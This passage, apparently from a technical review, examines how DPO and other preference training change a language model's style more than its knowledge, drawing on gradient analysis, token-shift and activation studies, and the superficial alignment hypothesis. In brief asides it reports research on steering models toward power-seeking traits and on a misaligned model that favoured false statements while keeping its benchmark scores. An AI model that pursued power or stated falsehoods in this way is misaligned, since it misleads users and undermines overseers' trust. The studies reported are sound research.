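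Plain DPO on these pairs, with β = 0.1, removed 80–82% of the listed phrases. It also lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores by 2–5% and writing quality, as scored by an LLM judge, by 6 to 15 points out of 100. Paech and colleagues then designed a loss that stops favoring a chosen token once it leads the rejected one by a set margin, and keeps the scores of all unrelated tokens close to the reference model's. It removed 83–92% of the phrases, kept MMLU and GSM8K within 1–3% of their original values and left writing quality within 1%. A stronger change in style therefore doesn't always bring a greater loss of capability.

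Researchers have also begun to use character training for dispositions that have little to do with conversational style. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote constitutions describing an agent that is cautious with money and other resources, and trained four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters on them. Each model wrote its own answers and learned to imitate the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that had the constitution in its prompt. All four could behave as described when prompted, but the two Gemma models learned the behavior through training much more readily than the two Qwen models. A small benchmark loss can therefore mean that training barely changed the model's behavior. Training did change the Qwen model of Çalık and Akkus, which won 89.5% of its votes while losing only three points on IFEval.

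On a separate set of questions about attitudes, all four cautious models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards over later ones. Dhoot and colleagues had not set out to teach this preference, and no test of knowledge or mathematics would detect the change.

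## Why do preference pairs change manner more than knowledge?

DPO trains on the difference between two answers, and the two answers in a style pair usually contain the same facts. The training signals about those facts largely cancel, while the signals about tone, wording and formatting remain. The cancellation is incomplete, and accuracy could change even if it were complete. If a model's casual answers are less accurate than its formal ones, training it to answer casually more often lowers its accuracy.

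### The gradient of the DPO loss

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the software computes the gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_\theta$, which measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. It then moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss.

For a single preference pair, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, where $m = \rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)$ is the margin between the two log-ratios. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model's probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the derivative of the margin. This leaves the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues give:

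$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma(-\beta m)}_{\text{pair weight}}\;\underbrace{\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big]}_{\text{direction}}$$

Here $g(y)$ is the gradient of the log-probability of answer $y$. A training step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and the pair weight determines how strongly. Both log-ratios start at zero, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5. At a margin of 5, the weight is about 0.38 if β is 0.1 and about 0.08 if β is 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model's output could degenerate.

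The reference model appears only in the pair weight, so it affects how long training keeps pushing on a pair but not the direction of the push. The pair weight also does not depend on how probable the two answers were to begin with. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this matters for forgetting. If the starting model already favours the chosen answer, the pair has little to teach but still changes the model's weights. If the starting model strongly favours the rejected answer, reversing that preference takes a large change to the weights.

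Kim and colleagues grouped preference pairs by a risk score based on the gap between the two answers' average log-probability per token. Models trained on the lowest-risk group lost 0.08 points of general capability, and those trained on the fourth group lost 0.84. A style pair may well have a wide gap if another model wrote the casual answer and the formal answer resembles what the model being trained would have written. Differences in length can also enlarge the gradient.

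### Why shared content largely cancels

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and so is its gradient:

$$g(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the chosen answer to the Mont Blanc question is "It boils at 84 °C, so be patient!" and the rejected one is "It boils at 84 °C at the summit." Both answers have the same tokens in the same context through "84 °C", so their terms for those tokens in the two sums are identical and cancel. All of the training signal comes from the endings, and it would be the same if both answers had said 100 °C.

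Most style pairs differ from the first word, as in "Cooler than you'd think! Around 84 °C" and "Water boils at approximately 84 °C". The token "84" follows different text in each answer, so its two gradients are similar but not identical. The size of the mismatch depends partly on the probability the model assigned to "84" in each context, because raising a token's raw score (the number the model converts into a probability) increases its log-probability at a rate of one minus its current probability.

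Suppose the model gives "84" a probability of 0.70 after the chatty opening of the chosen answer and 0.95 after the formal opening of the rejected one. The chosen answer pushes the score of "84" up by 0.30 units, and the rejected answer pushes it down by 0.05. If the same weights produce the score in both contexts, the net push is 0.25 upward. If the two probabilities were swapped, the net push would be downward, even though "84" is the correct temperature and appears in both answers.

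Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe the ideal case with a short piece of algebra. They split the probability of each answer into two factors. One is the model's utility $u$, its chance of producing a coherent answer that fits the task, and the other is its preference for one side of a contrast, such as casual over formal. If both answers share the same utility, it cancels from their ratio:

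$$\frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{P(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{P(u \mid x)\,P(\text{casual} \mid x)}{P(u \mid x)\,P(\text{formal} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{casual} \mid x)}{P(\text{formal} \mid x)}$$

This assumes that utility is independent of the preference. The DPO loss contains only such ratios, so a term that cancels has no effect on it. Utility could therefore collapse equally for both answers without raising the loss.

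Xu and colleagues saw a decline of this kind when they varied the strength of a trained change in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They altered one of a layer's weight matrices, added LoRA matrices, or added a fixed vector to the activations. With all three methods, preference for the target behaviour rose roughly in proportion to strength and then levelled off, while utility peaked near zero strength and fell as the change grew. They suggest that strong changes push activations outside the region that the later layers learned to handle during pretraining.

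Their targets included psychopathic traits and power-seeking, which are quite different from casual speech. They also calculated utility by adding up the probabilities of the two matched answers, so a decline means that probability moved to other answers, some of which may have been good.

### Probability that leaves both answers

DPO can make even the chosen answer less probable, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Halving the rejected answer's probability widens the margin by 0.69, as much as doubling the chosen answer's, and the rejected answer's probability can be halved indefinitely while the chosen answer's cannot rise above one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the logarithm amplifies the rejected answer's influence for a similar reason. It also argues that when both answers become less probable, the lost probability goes to answers outside the training data.

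Displacement seems to get worse when the chosen and rejected answers are similar. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves that it arises from similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers. In the paper's more general experiments, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) offers a related explanation and proposes weakening the rejected answer's influence by multiplying its reward by a factor between 0 and 1.

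This complicates the advice to give both answers identical content. Matching the content closely keeps the model from accidentally learning facts from the pair, but it may also increase displacement. The harm from displacement depends on the task. Lowering the probability of one friendly greeting does little harm because there are many others, but a mathematics problem may have only one correct result. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier papers in which DPO lowered mathematics and reasoning performance.

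A preference pair also affects answers that it does not contain. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment with one gradient step on one pair. The chosen answer and answers similar in meaning to it became more probable, and the rejected answer became less probable. The probabilities of unrelated answers barely changed.

Style training needs this spillover. Without it, Çalık and Akkus's 10,884 pairs would have taught their models to be casual only on those 10,884 prompts. For teaching knowledge, spillover is a poor substitute for direct training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the DPO loss has no explicit signal to raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the pairs. If no pair mentions a correct fact, training can make it more or less probable only through weights it shares with the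 responses in the pairs.

### Reweighting the answers a model already has

The ideal solution to the RLHF objective, which is also DPO's target, multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales so that the total is one. The rescaling disappears when one compares two answers, $a$ and $b$, to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

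Training doesn't change the relative odds of two answers with equal rewards. If the reward depends only on style, training multiplies the probabilities of a correct casual answer and an incorrect casual answer by the same factor, so the model remains as accurate within each style as it was before.

The formula adds no facts, since an answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models give almost every string of tokens a tiny probability, so a large enough reward could in principle make any answer likely. But a 20-fold increase in probability, which would transform a model's tone, only raises a one-in-a-million answer to one in 50,000.

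In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) interpret the same formula as a Bayesian update, which revises probabilities using new evidence. The reference model provides the initial probabilities, the preference data provide information such as "the answer is safe", and the trained model combines the two. On this view, style pairs provide the information that the answer is casual, which applies equally to true and false answers.

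Won and colleagues also connect this to likelihood displacement. Information that fits many answers tends to spread out the model's probability, while information that singles out a few answers concentrates it. In their experiments on instruction-following data, the broad kind seemed important for general instruction following and the narrow kind for knowledge questions. A preference for casual speech fits very many answers, so it is presumably the broad kind.

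### How accuracy can fall when no pair mentions it

Suppose a hypothetical model answers factual questions formally 88% of the time and casually 12%. Its formal answers are correct in 72 of 88 cases, or about 82%, and its casual answers in 8 of 12, or about 67%. Training makes every casual answer 20 times as likely relative to the formal answers, whether or not it is correct.

| Answer | Before training | Casual answers × 20 | Rescaled to total 1 |
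|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, correct | 0.08 | 1.60 | 0.488 |
| Casual, wrong | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.244 |
| Formal, correct | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.220 |
| Formal, wrong | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.049 |
| Total | 1.00 | 3.28 | 1.00 |

Casual answers rise from 12% to about 73% of the total. Accuracy falls from 80% to about 71% because the model uses its less accurate casual style more often. Its accuracy within each style is unchanged, and the pairs contained no information about correctness.

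If both styles had been 80% accurate, accuracy would have stayed at 80%. The general rule is

$$\Delta A = (c' - c)(a_{\text{casual}} - a_{\text{formal}})$$

where $\Delta A$ is the change in accuracy, $c$ and $c'$ are the share of casual answers before and after training, and the two $a$ terms are the starting accuracy in each style. Style training is neutral only where style and accuracy are independent in the starting model. If the casual answers had been the more accurate ones, the same training would have improved the model.

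The KL penalty is about the same in the harmless and harmful cases, because the casual share grows by the same amount in both, giving a divergence from the starting model of about 1.0. The penalty limits how far the model moves, whether or not the movement reduces accuracy.

A weak preference is also enough to produce a factor of 20. With β = 0.1, the reward difference only has to be 0.3, since $e^{3}$ is about 20. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference corresponds to people choosing the casual answer just 57% of the time. Constructed datasets contain a much stronger preference because they mark the casual answer as better in every pair. No finite reward difference fits such labels perfectly, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and in practice the length of training and the step size limit the change. If the made-up model came to answer only in the casual style, its accuracy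 would be 67%.

A developer can check for this problem before training by having the starting model answer benchmark questions in both styles and comparing the scores. This gives only an estimate, because a prompted casual answer may differ from a spontaneous one. Casual answers might do worse on mathematics if they skip the working. Experiments on warmth directly test whether a friendlier manner reduces accuracy.

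The example describes an ideal reweighting, in which each answer's probability moves independently. A real network produces all its answers with the same weights, so changing one answer's probability can also change others, which can add to the loss or reduce it. Finding out how close DPO comes to changing only manner therefore requires measurements on trained models.

### Which tokens change

The best-known measurement, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compares a pretrained model with its aligned version one token at a time. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the aligned model write an answer, always picking its most probable token. At every position, they gave the pretrained model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had picked.

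Across 1,000 examples, the pretrained Llama 2 7B and the aligned Llama 2 Chat had the same top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions. The aligned model's token was among the pretrained model's top three at 92.2% of positions. Lin and colleagues called the remaining 7.8% "shifted". Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models also had low shares of shifted tokens.

The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", along with the openings of refusals and safety warnings. In an answer about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the figures for its weight and length were all unshifted. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Lin and colleagues saw this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that alignment mainly teaches a model which style to use for knowledge it already has.

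The method makes the two models look more alike than they are in use. At every position, the pretrained model gets a prefix that the aligned model wrote, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. On its own, it might have repeated the question or gone off topic. Even with 77.7% agreement, the pretrained model would have picked a different token at about 45 positions in a 200-token answer.

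A change at a few positions can also have large effects. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a pretrained Qwen 2.5 32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's final answer is right. One version was trained with SimpleRL and the other with DAPO. The token probabilities had hardly changed at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and 83% for DAPO.

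The researchers then generated solutions with one model, substituting the other model's token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. They tested these mixtures on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems.

| Training method | Swap | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into pretrained model's answers | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → above 25% |
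| SimpleRL | Pretrained model's tokens into trained model's answers | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's tokens into pretrained model's answers | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → above 44% |
| DAPO | Pretrained model's tokens into trained model's answers | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → below 8.5% |

The pretrained model's substitute tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader but gradually derailed the solution. Where the models differed most, more than 80% of the trained models' first choices were already among the pretrained model's top three. Lin and colleagues' measure would therefore classify this training as superficial, even though it tripled or quintupled accuracy on hard mathematics. So we can't conclude from a low count of shifted tokens that training left reasoning unchanged.

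The training method affects the pattern too. The Qwen Pilot Team found that SFT changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which applied Lin and colleagues' ranking method to reasoning models, reports that SFT shifted many formatting and descriptive words, while reinforcement learning acted more selectively on mathematical and procedural terms.

In the most relevant comparison for DPO, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*Beyond Under-Alignment*, 2024) started from models that could already chat. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 2,730 pairs of biographies in which the chosen answer had fewer factual errors. After DPO, shifted tokens were almost three times as frequent in new biographies as in answers on other open-ended topics, so the training had changed the model mostly on the kind of text it covered.

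These pairs rewarded accuracy directly but did little to improve knowledge in general. Yuan and colleagues ran the same experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct with five preference-training methods, including DPO. Nearly all made biographies more accurate, but gains on other open-ended topics were minimal, and scores fell on short factual questions and questions with a false premise. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that was too weak to generalize, because so few tokens shifted outside biographies. The Qwen experiments suggest caution about that explanation, since a handful of shifted tokens can be enough to ruin an answer.

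### DPO as a shift in one direction

Other researchers have looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Just before choosing a token, a model has condensed the prompt and the answer so far into one long list of numbers, the final hidden state $h$. Each token $y$ in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, $e_y$, and the token's score is the inner product of the two lists, written $\langle h, e_y \rangle$. For two candidate tokens, the difference in log-probability is then

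$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = \langle h,\; e_{y_w} - e_{y_l} \rangle$$

Training can favour the chosen token by moving the hidden state $h$ in the direction $e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}$. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that this is roughly all DPO does, and that it moves the hidden states for different prompts in nearly the same direction.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two general preference datasets and recorded its final hidden states on new prompts before and after training. The shift for each prompt was close to the average shift. Their cosine similarity was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96, where 1 means an identical direction. When the researchers broke the shifts down into independent directions, the second-largest component was less than a tenth the size of the largest.

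Raina and colleagues also tried to undo the training by subtracting the average shift from the trained model's activations. Its alignment and safety scores fell back almost to the original model's. Adding a preference direction to the original model improved its scores, but adding too much of it made the answers drift away from the question.

If the shift were the same for every prompt, that would explain why style training tends to spare knowledge. Adding a fixed vector $v$ to the final hidden state changes the score of each token $y$ by $\langle v, e_y \rangle$, so the same tokens gain or lose the same amount whatever the question. This could make exclamation marks more common everywhere, but it could not teach the model a new fact, such as the boiling point of a substance.

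Such a shift could still reduce accuracy, mainly on questions the model had barely been getting right. Suppose it favours "100" over the correct answer, "84", by 0.5. A model that gave "84" a 99% probability would still give it about 98%. A model split 60–40 in favour of "84" would now slightly favour "100" and get the question wrong.

Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO changes how a model behaves without changing what it believes, but their measurements don't fully support this. Most of their results come from one model, and they set β to 1, ten times the value Çalık and Akkus used in their style-training runs. The lower value requires larger movements, which may be less uniform. Raina and colleagues also found a return to the original alignment and safety scores, which is weaker evidence than a return to the original answers.

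The derivation also has a gap. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) points out that for whole answers, the equation is exact only at the position where the two answers first differ. After that, the model is choosing tokens in two different contexts. Different pairs of tokens also give different directions, so the equation alone cannot explain why all the shifts should point in the same direction.

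Jafari and colleagues tested how well a single direction in a model's activations describes different kinds of change. They used the DPO loss to train small additions to the model's attention layers, which combine information from earlier tokens, so that one model could take on many traits on request. For 150 traits and six models, they compared the resulting shift in activations with a fixed direction computed by a standard steering method. The two matched well for changes of language or output format, but less well for changes in how a text develops or frames an argument.

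A low match rules out only that direction, since another might fit better. Still, the result suggests that contractions, emojis and short sentences might need little more than a constant shift, while humour that depends on what the user has just said probably needs changes that vary with the context. MMLU and TruthfulQA scores generally changed little after this training, with no consistent decline across the models.

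### What happens in the rest of the network

A simple shift in the last layer can have complicated causes. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025) traces DPO's effect on toxic language to small changes across all the neurons in the feed-forward layers. Yet the paper also describes a way to imitate this effect by shifting activations along a single representation of toxicity. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did, without changing any weights.

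In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) switched off one component of a model at a time, such as an attention head, and measured whether the preferred behaviour became stronger or weaker. They found a similar mixture of components that supported the behaviour and components that worked against it, and switching off a single component sometimes reversed the outcome. DPO substantially rearranged these effects. It could weaken the opposing components but did not always remove their influence.

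These findings are compatible with Raina and colleagues' measurements. Every component adds its output to a shared running total that determines the final hidden state, so many small changes throughout the network can add up to a nearly uniform shift at the end. Those changes could still have side effects, because the components that training changed to produce a casual tone may also contribute to other tasks.

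Zhang and colleagues also built an alternative to DPO that leaves the model's weights frozen and learns adjustments to the activations at a few selected points, using between 256 and 16,384 trained parameters. Even the largest version trains only a quarter as many parameters as a rank-8 LoRA addition to a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. On three tasks (answering from a supplied document, steering the sentiment of film reviews and summarizing posts), it performed about as well as publicly released DPO models. The comparison did not match training data or computing power, but the result suggests that the original models could already produce the preferred behaviour, since so few parameters leave little room for new knowledge.

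Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, mapped where a model stores factual knowledge by copying hidden states between runs. They gave the model a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, and a false one, such as that Seattle is in France. For each layer and token position, they copied the hidden state from the true statement's run into the false statement's run and measured how far this moved the model's output from "false" towards "true".

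For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of the pretrained and instruct models were almost the same, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements. When Du and colleagues copied hidden states from the pretrained model into the instruct model, they nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Training had apparently added some new ways of representing knowledge while keeping the old ones usable. It left the internal direction that separates true statements from false ones almost unchanged, but substantially changed the direction associated with refusing requests.

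The statements were short and simple. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of preference pairs, because the instruct model had been through several kinds of training. The maps show where a model stores a fact, but they do not measure how often it states that fact to a user. A model like Maiya and colleagues' misaligned Qwen, which kept nearly all of its MMLU score while favouring false statements, could have a nearly perfect map.

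## Is it true that alignment teaches only style?

No, although it sometimes teaches little besides style. Alignment here means the SFT and preference training that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Some alignment runs have changed a model's style while its test scores stayed about the same, and others have raised mathematics scores by more than ten points. With preference pairs, the result depends mostly on how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones. The belief that only style changes comes from a 2023 experiment that used no preference pairs.

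### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Lin and colleagues later supported with their token comparisons. *LIMA* proposed that alignment teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a pretrained model can already write like a forum poster, an encyclopedia or a helpful assistant, and alignment picks out the assistant. If the hypothesis is right, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

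To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompt-answer pairs, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They made the prompts as varied as possible but kept the answers in one style, for instance by dropping Stack Exchange answers written in the first person.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of leading chatbots of early 2023. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat a copy of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. The workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of comparisons, but LIMA's results were strong for a model trained on 1,000 examples.

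### Copying a chatbot's manner

Later that month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* how far such ratings can diverge from accuracy. They fine-tuned pretrained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

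On the benchmarks MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions (factual questions about subjects on Wikipedia), however, the imitation models scored no better than the pretrained models they started from, and sometimes worse. Starting from a larger pretrained model improved the scores, but adding more conversations did not.

One published example compares ChatGPT's answer to a question about reinforcement learning with an imitation model's answer. Both open with an overview, list the differences between two algorithms and close with a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitation model's is wrong throughout. A rater who doesn't know the subject can judge little besides the layout and the confident tone, which are the same in both.

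These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the models learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. They also weaken the evidence for the hypothesis, because LIMA supported it largely with the same kind of human comparison. In one exception, the imitation examples covered the skill being tested. Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and its accuracy on that benchmark rose sharply, approaching ChatGPT's.

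### Reasoning keeps improving after the style is learned

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the evidence came mostly from open-ended chat, where there is no objectively right answer. They fine-tuned two copies of the pretrained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples each. The copy trained on LIMA data then solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, while the copy trained on GSM8K problems with worked solutions solved 46.5%.

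GPT-4o, used as a judge, nevertheless preferred the LIMA copy's answers on 84.4% of those problems and the more accurate copy's on 0.24%. Its preferences agreed better with accuracy on questions that require combining several facts. It favoured the copy trained on such questions by 57% to 20%, and that copy was also more accurate, at 36% against 21%.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained models on increasing numbers of examples and had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. The training solutions followed a fixed format of sub-questions with their answers, then a final result. Most formatting errors disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500 problems. Accuracy rose as a power of the number of examples on several tasks and in three model families. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

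This clearly refutes the idea that a few examples bring a model to its best performance. It is weaker evidence about where capabilities come from. Pretraining data includes a lot of school arithmetic, so the 7,500 problems may have taught the model something new or may have made it use an existing skill more reliably, and the accuracy curve would look the same either way.

Another of their experiments shows that scores can rise without new facts. They trained Llama 3 8B to answer multi-step questions, using no news from after March 2023, when its pretraining data ended. On direct questions about 100 later events, the model got 8% right before this training and 32% after. It must therefore have become better at using what it already knew, perhaps by making informed guesses.

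### How much can the output layer do alone?

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the two kinds of change inside the network. The researchers froze all the layers of a pretrained Llama 2 that produce the final hidden state $h_t$. They trained only an addition, $\Delta W$, to the output matrix $W$, which turns that state into token scores. The aim was to reproduce the token probabilities of the aligned version, Llama 2 Chat:

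$$\min_{\Delta W} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P_t^{\text{chat}} \,\Big\|\, \mathrm{softmax}\big((W + \Delta W)\,h_t\big)\Big)$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. For a given text, the frozen layers compute the same hidden states as before, so $\Delta W$ changes only which words the model picks based on those states. Chen and colleagues call whatever $\Delta W$ can recover "superficial knowledge". The table gives percentages, except for the toxicity score, where lower is better.

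| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, pretrained | 3.7 | 34 | 0.77 |
| With new output layer | 14.0 | 66 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0 | 68 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 13B, pretrained | 6.6 | 23 | 0.85 |
| With new output layer | 22.6 | 55 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 32.4 | 71 | 0.00 |

The new output layer eliminated toxic answers and matched the chat models on a test of harmful requests. On GSM8K, it recovered 53% of the chat model's gain at 7 billion parameters and 62% at 13 billion. On TruthfulQA, it recovered 94% at 7 billion and 67% at 13 billion. The remaining gaps are the study's main evidence that alignment changes more than style.

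One of the problems asks for the total cost of three dozen donuts at \$68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at \$80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at \$55 a dozen. The pretrained model ignored the quantities and added the three prices, which gave \$203. With the new output layer, it set out the steps as the chat model does and correctly found the subtotals of \$204, \$160 and \$330, but it added them up to \$894. The chat model got the correct total of \$694.

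Even the superficial part of alignment made the 7-billion-parameter model nearly four times as accurate on GSM8K, apparently because the model now wrote out its working. Writing out the steps is a matter of style, so a test that attributes every gain in accuracy to knowledge would misclassify this one.

A "superficial" change in this sense can still be large. Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so $\Delta W$ contains about 131 million numbers. Restricting training to the last layer is one possible definition of a shallow change. Chen and colleagues chose it because that layer cannot alter how the model combines information from earlier tokens.

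### Superficiality as program length

The critics and defenders of the hypothesis were using different tests, partly because its original wording left "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity. A task $T$ consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the target:

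$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solved 90% of grade-school word problems from scratch would have to be long, since it would need to handle English as well as arithmetic. A program that can call on a language model might need to be little more than a good prompt. The conditional complexity measures this second case, where $P_\theta$ is a program with access to the model's weights $\theta$:

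$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks have high complexity on their own but low complexity given a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Each program's length is an upper limit on the complexity of reaching its score. Some programs contained a compressed prompt with a few worked examples. Others contained compressed training data, which they unpacked and used to fine-tune the model before answering. A third group contained trained LoRA weights. The length excluded the code of standard software libraries. Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, training data among medium-length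 ones, and LoRA weights among the longest.

On GSM8K, the three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as long, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs improved little on that score. Even the 151-kilobyte program is only slightly larger than a rank-8 LoRA addition to a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which takes up 131 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. For translation from English to French, a program of less than 500 bytes raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation.

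Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after full post-training (SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning). The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%, and about 3 megabytes to reach its best IFEval score. After post-training, the model performed near its best with almost no help, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Post-training also raised the best scores. For SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Both models had seen the GSM8K and IFEval training data in post-training, which may account for some of these changes.

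### What the new definition settles

The new definition resolves a disagreement about what counts as evidence. Earlier supporters of the hypothesis had pointed to the small number of examples needed, the small number of weights changed or the success of prompting alone. All three are ways of writing a short program, so the programs' lengths can be compared directly. The comparison also shows that some arguments are weak, such as the argument that a fine-tuning update can be compressed to one bit per weight. For SmolLM3, that update still takes 3 billion bits, about 100 times the size of the whole compressed GSM8K training set.

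The new definition changes the question Raghavendra and colleagues raised more than it answers it. They showed that 100 examples don't bring a model to its best score, and the 32-billion-parameter results also show that the last points are hard to gain. The earlier hypothesis predicted otherwise, but the new one concerns only how much information a given score requires. No principled cut-off exists for how short a program must be to count as superficial, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole trade-off between program length and score.

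A more direct objection to Chen and colleagues is that failure when training only the last layer does not show that a task needs a lot of new information. A short prompt or a small LoRA addition can change computations in every layer. On GSM8K, training only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B produced programs that were longer and less accurate than the alternatives.

For someone training a model's style, the main change is in the meaning of "superficial". In 2023 it meant that alignment changed the format of answers. In the 2026 version it means that the adaptation needs little information, so even one that gets a model to solve 72% of GSM8K problems can count as superficial. A small update can therefore greatly raise or lower a model's accuracy. For example, an instruction to answer every mathematics problem with a joke would lower it, and would fit in far fewer than 545 bytes. So the new hypothesis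 doesn't imply that brief style training will leave accuracy unchanged.

### Preference training that raises task scores

Developers also use DPO specifically to improve capabilities. *Olmo 3* gives scores for each model immediately before and after its DPO stage. The Instruct models answer directly, and the Think model writes out a long chain of reasoning first. Many of the preference pairs contrast a large Qwen 3 model's answer with a small one's. Nobody checked each pair for correctness, but the larger model is right far more often. In thinking mode, it solves 71% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 15% for the smaller one.

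| Benchmark | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B | Think 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 → 79.6 | 74.4 → 86.6 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 → 23.5 | 12.7 → 35.2 | 73.5 → 76.0 |
| BBH | 51.0 → 69.3 | 69.0 → 82.1 | 88.8 → 89.1 |
| GPQA | 30.0 → 37.9 | 41.3 → 47.9 | 55.7 → 57.6 |
| MMLU | 67.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 | 85.3 → 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 → 18.8 | 35.4 → 49.6 | 75.8 → 81.9 |
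| IFEval | 81.7 → 82.0 | 87.7 → 87.3 | 83.9 → 80.6 |

The Instruct models gained 12 to 14 points on MATH and 13 to 18 on BBH. MMLU scores changed by at most 3 points, so knowledge changed much less than problem-solving. IFEval scores stayed level for the Instruct models but fell for the Think model, by 3.3 points in this table and 1.4 in another table of the same report.

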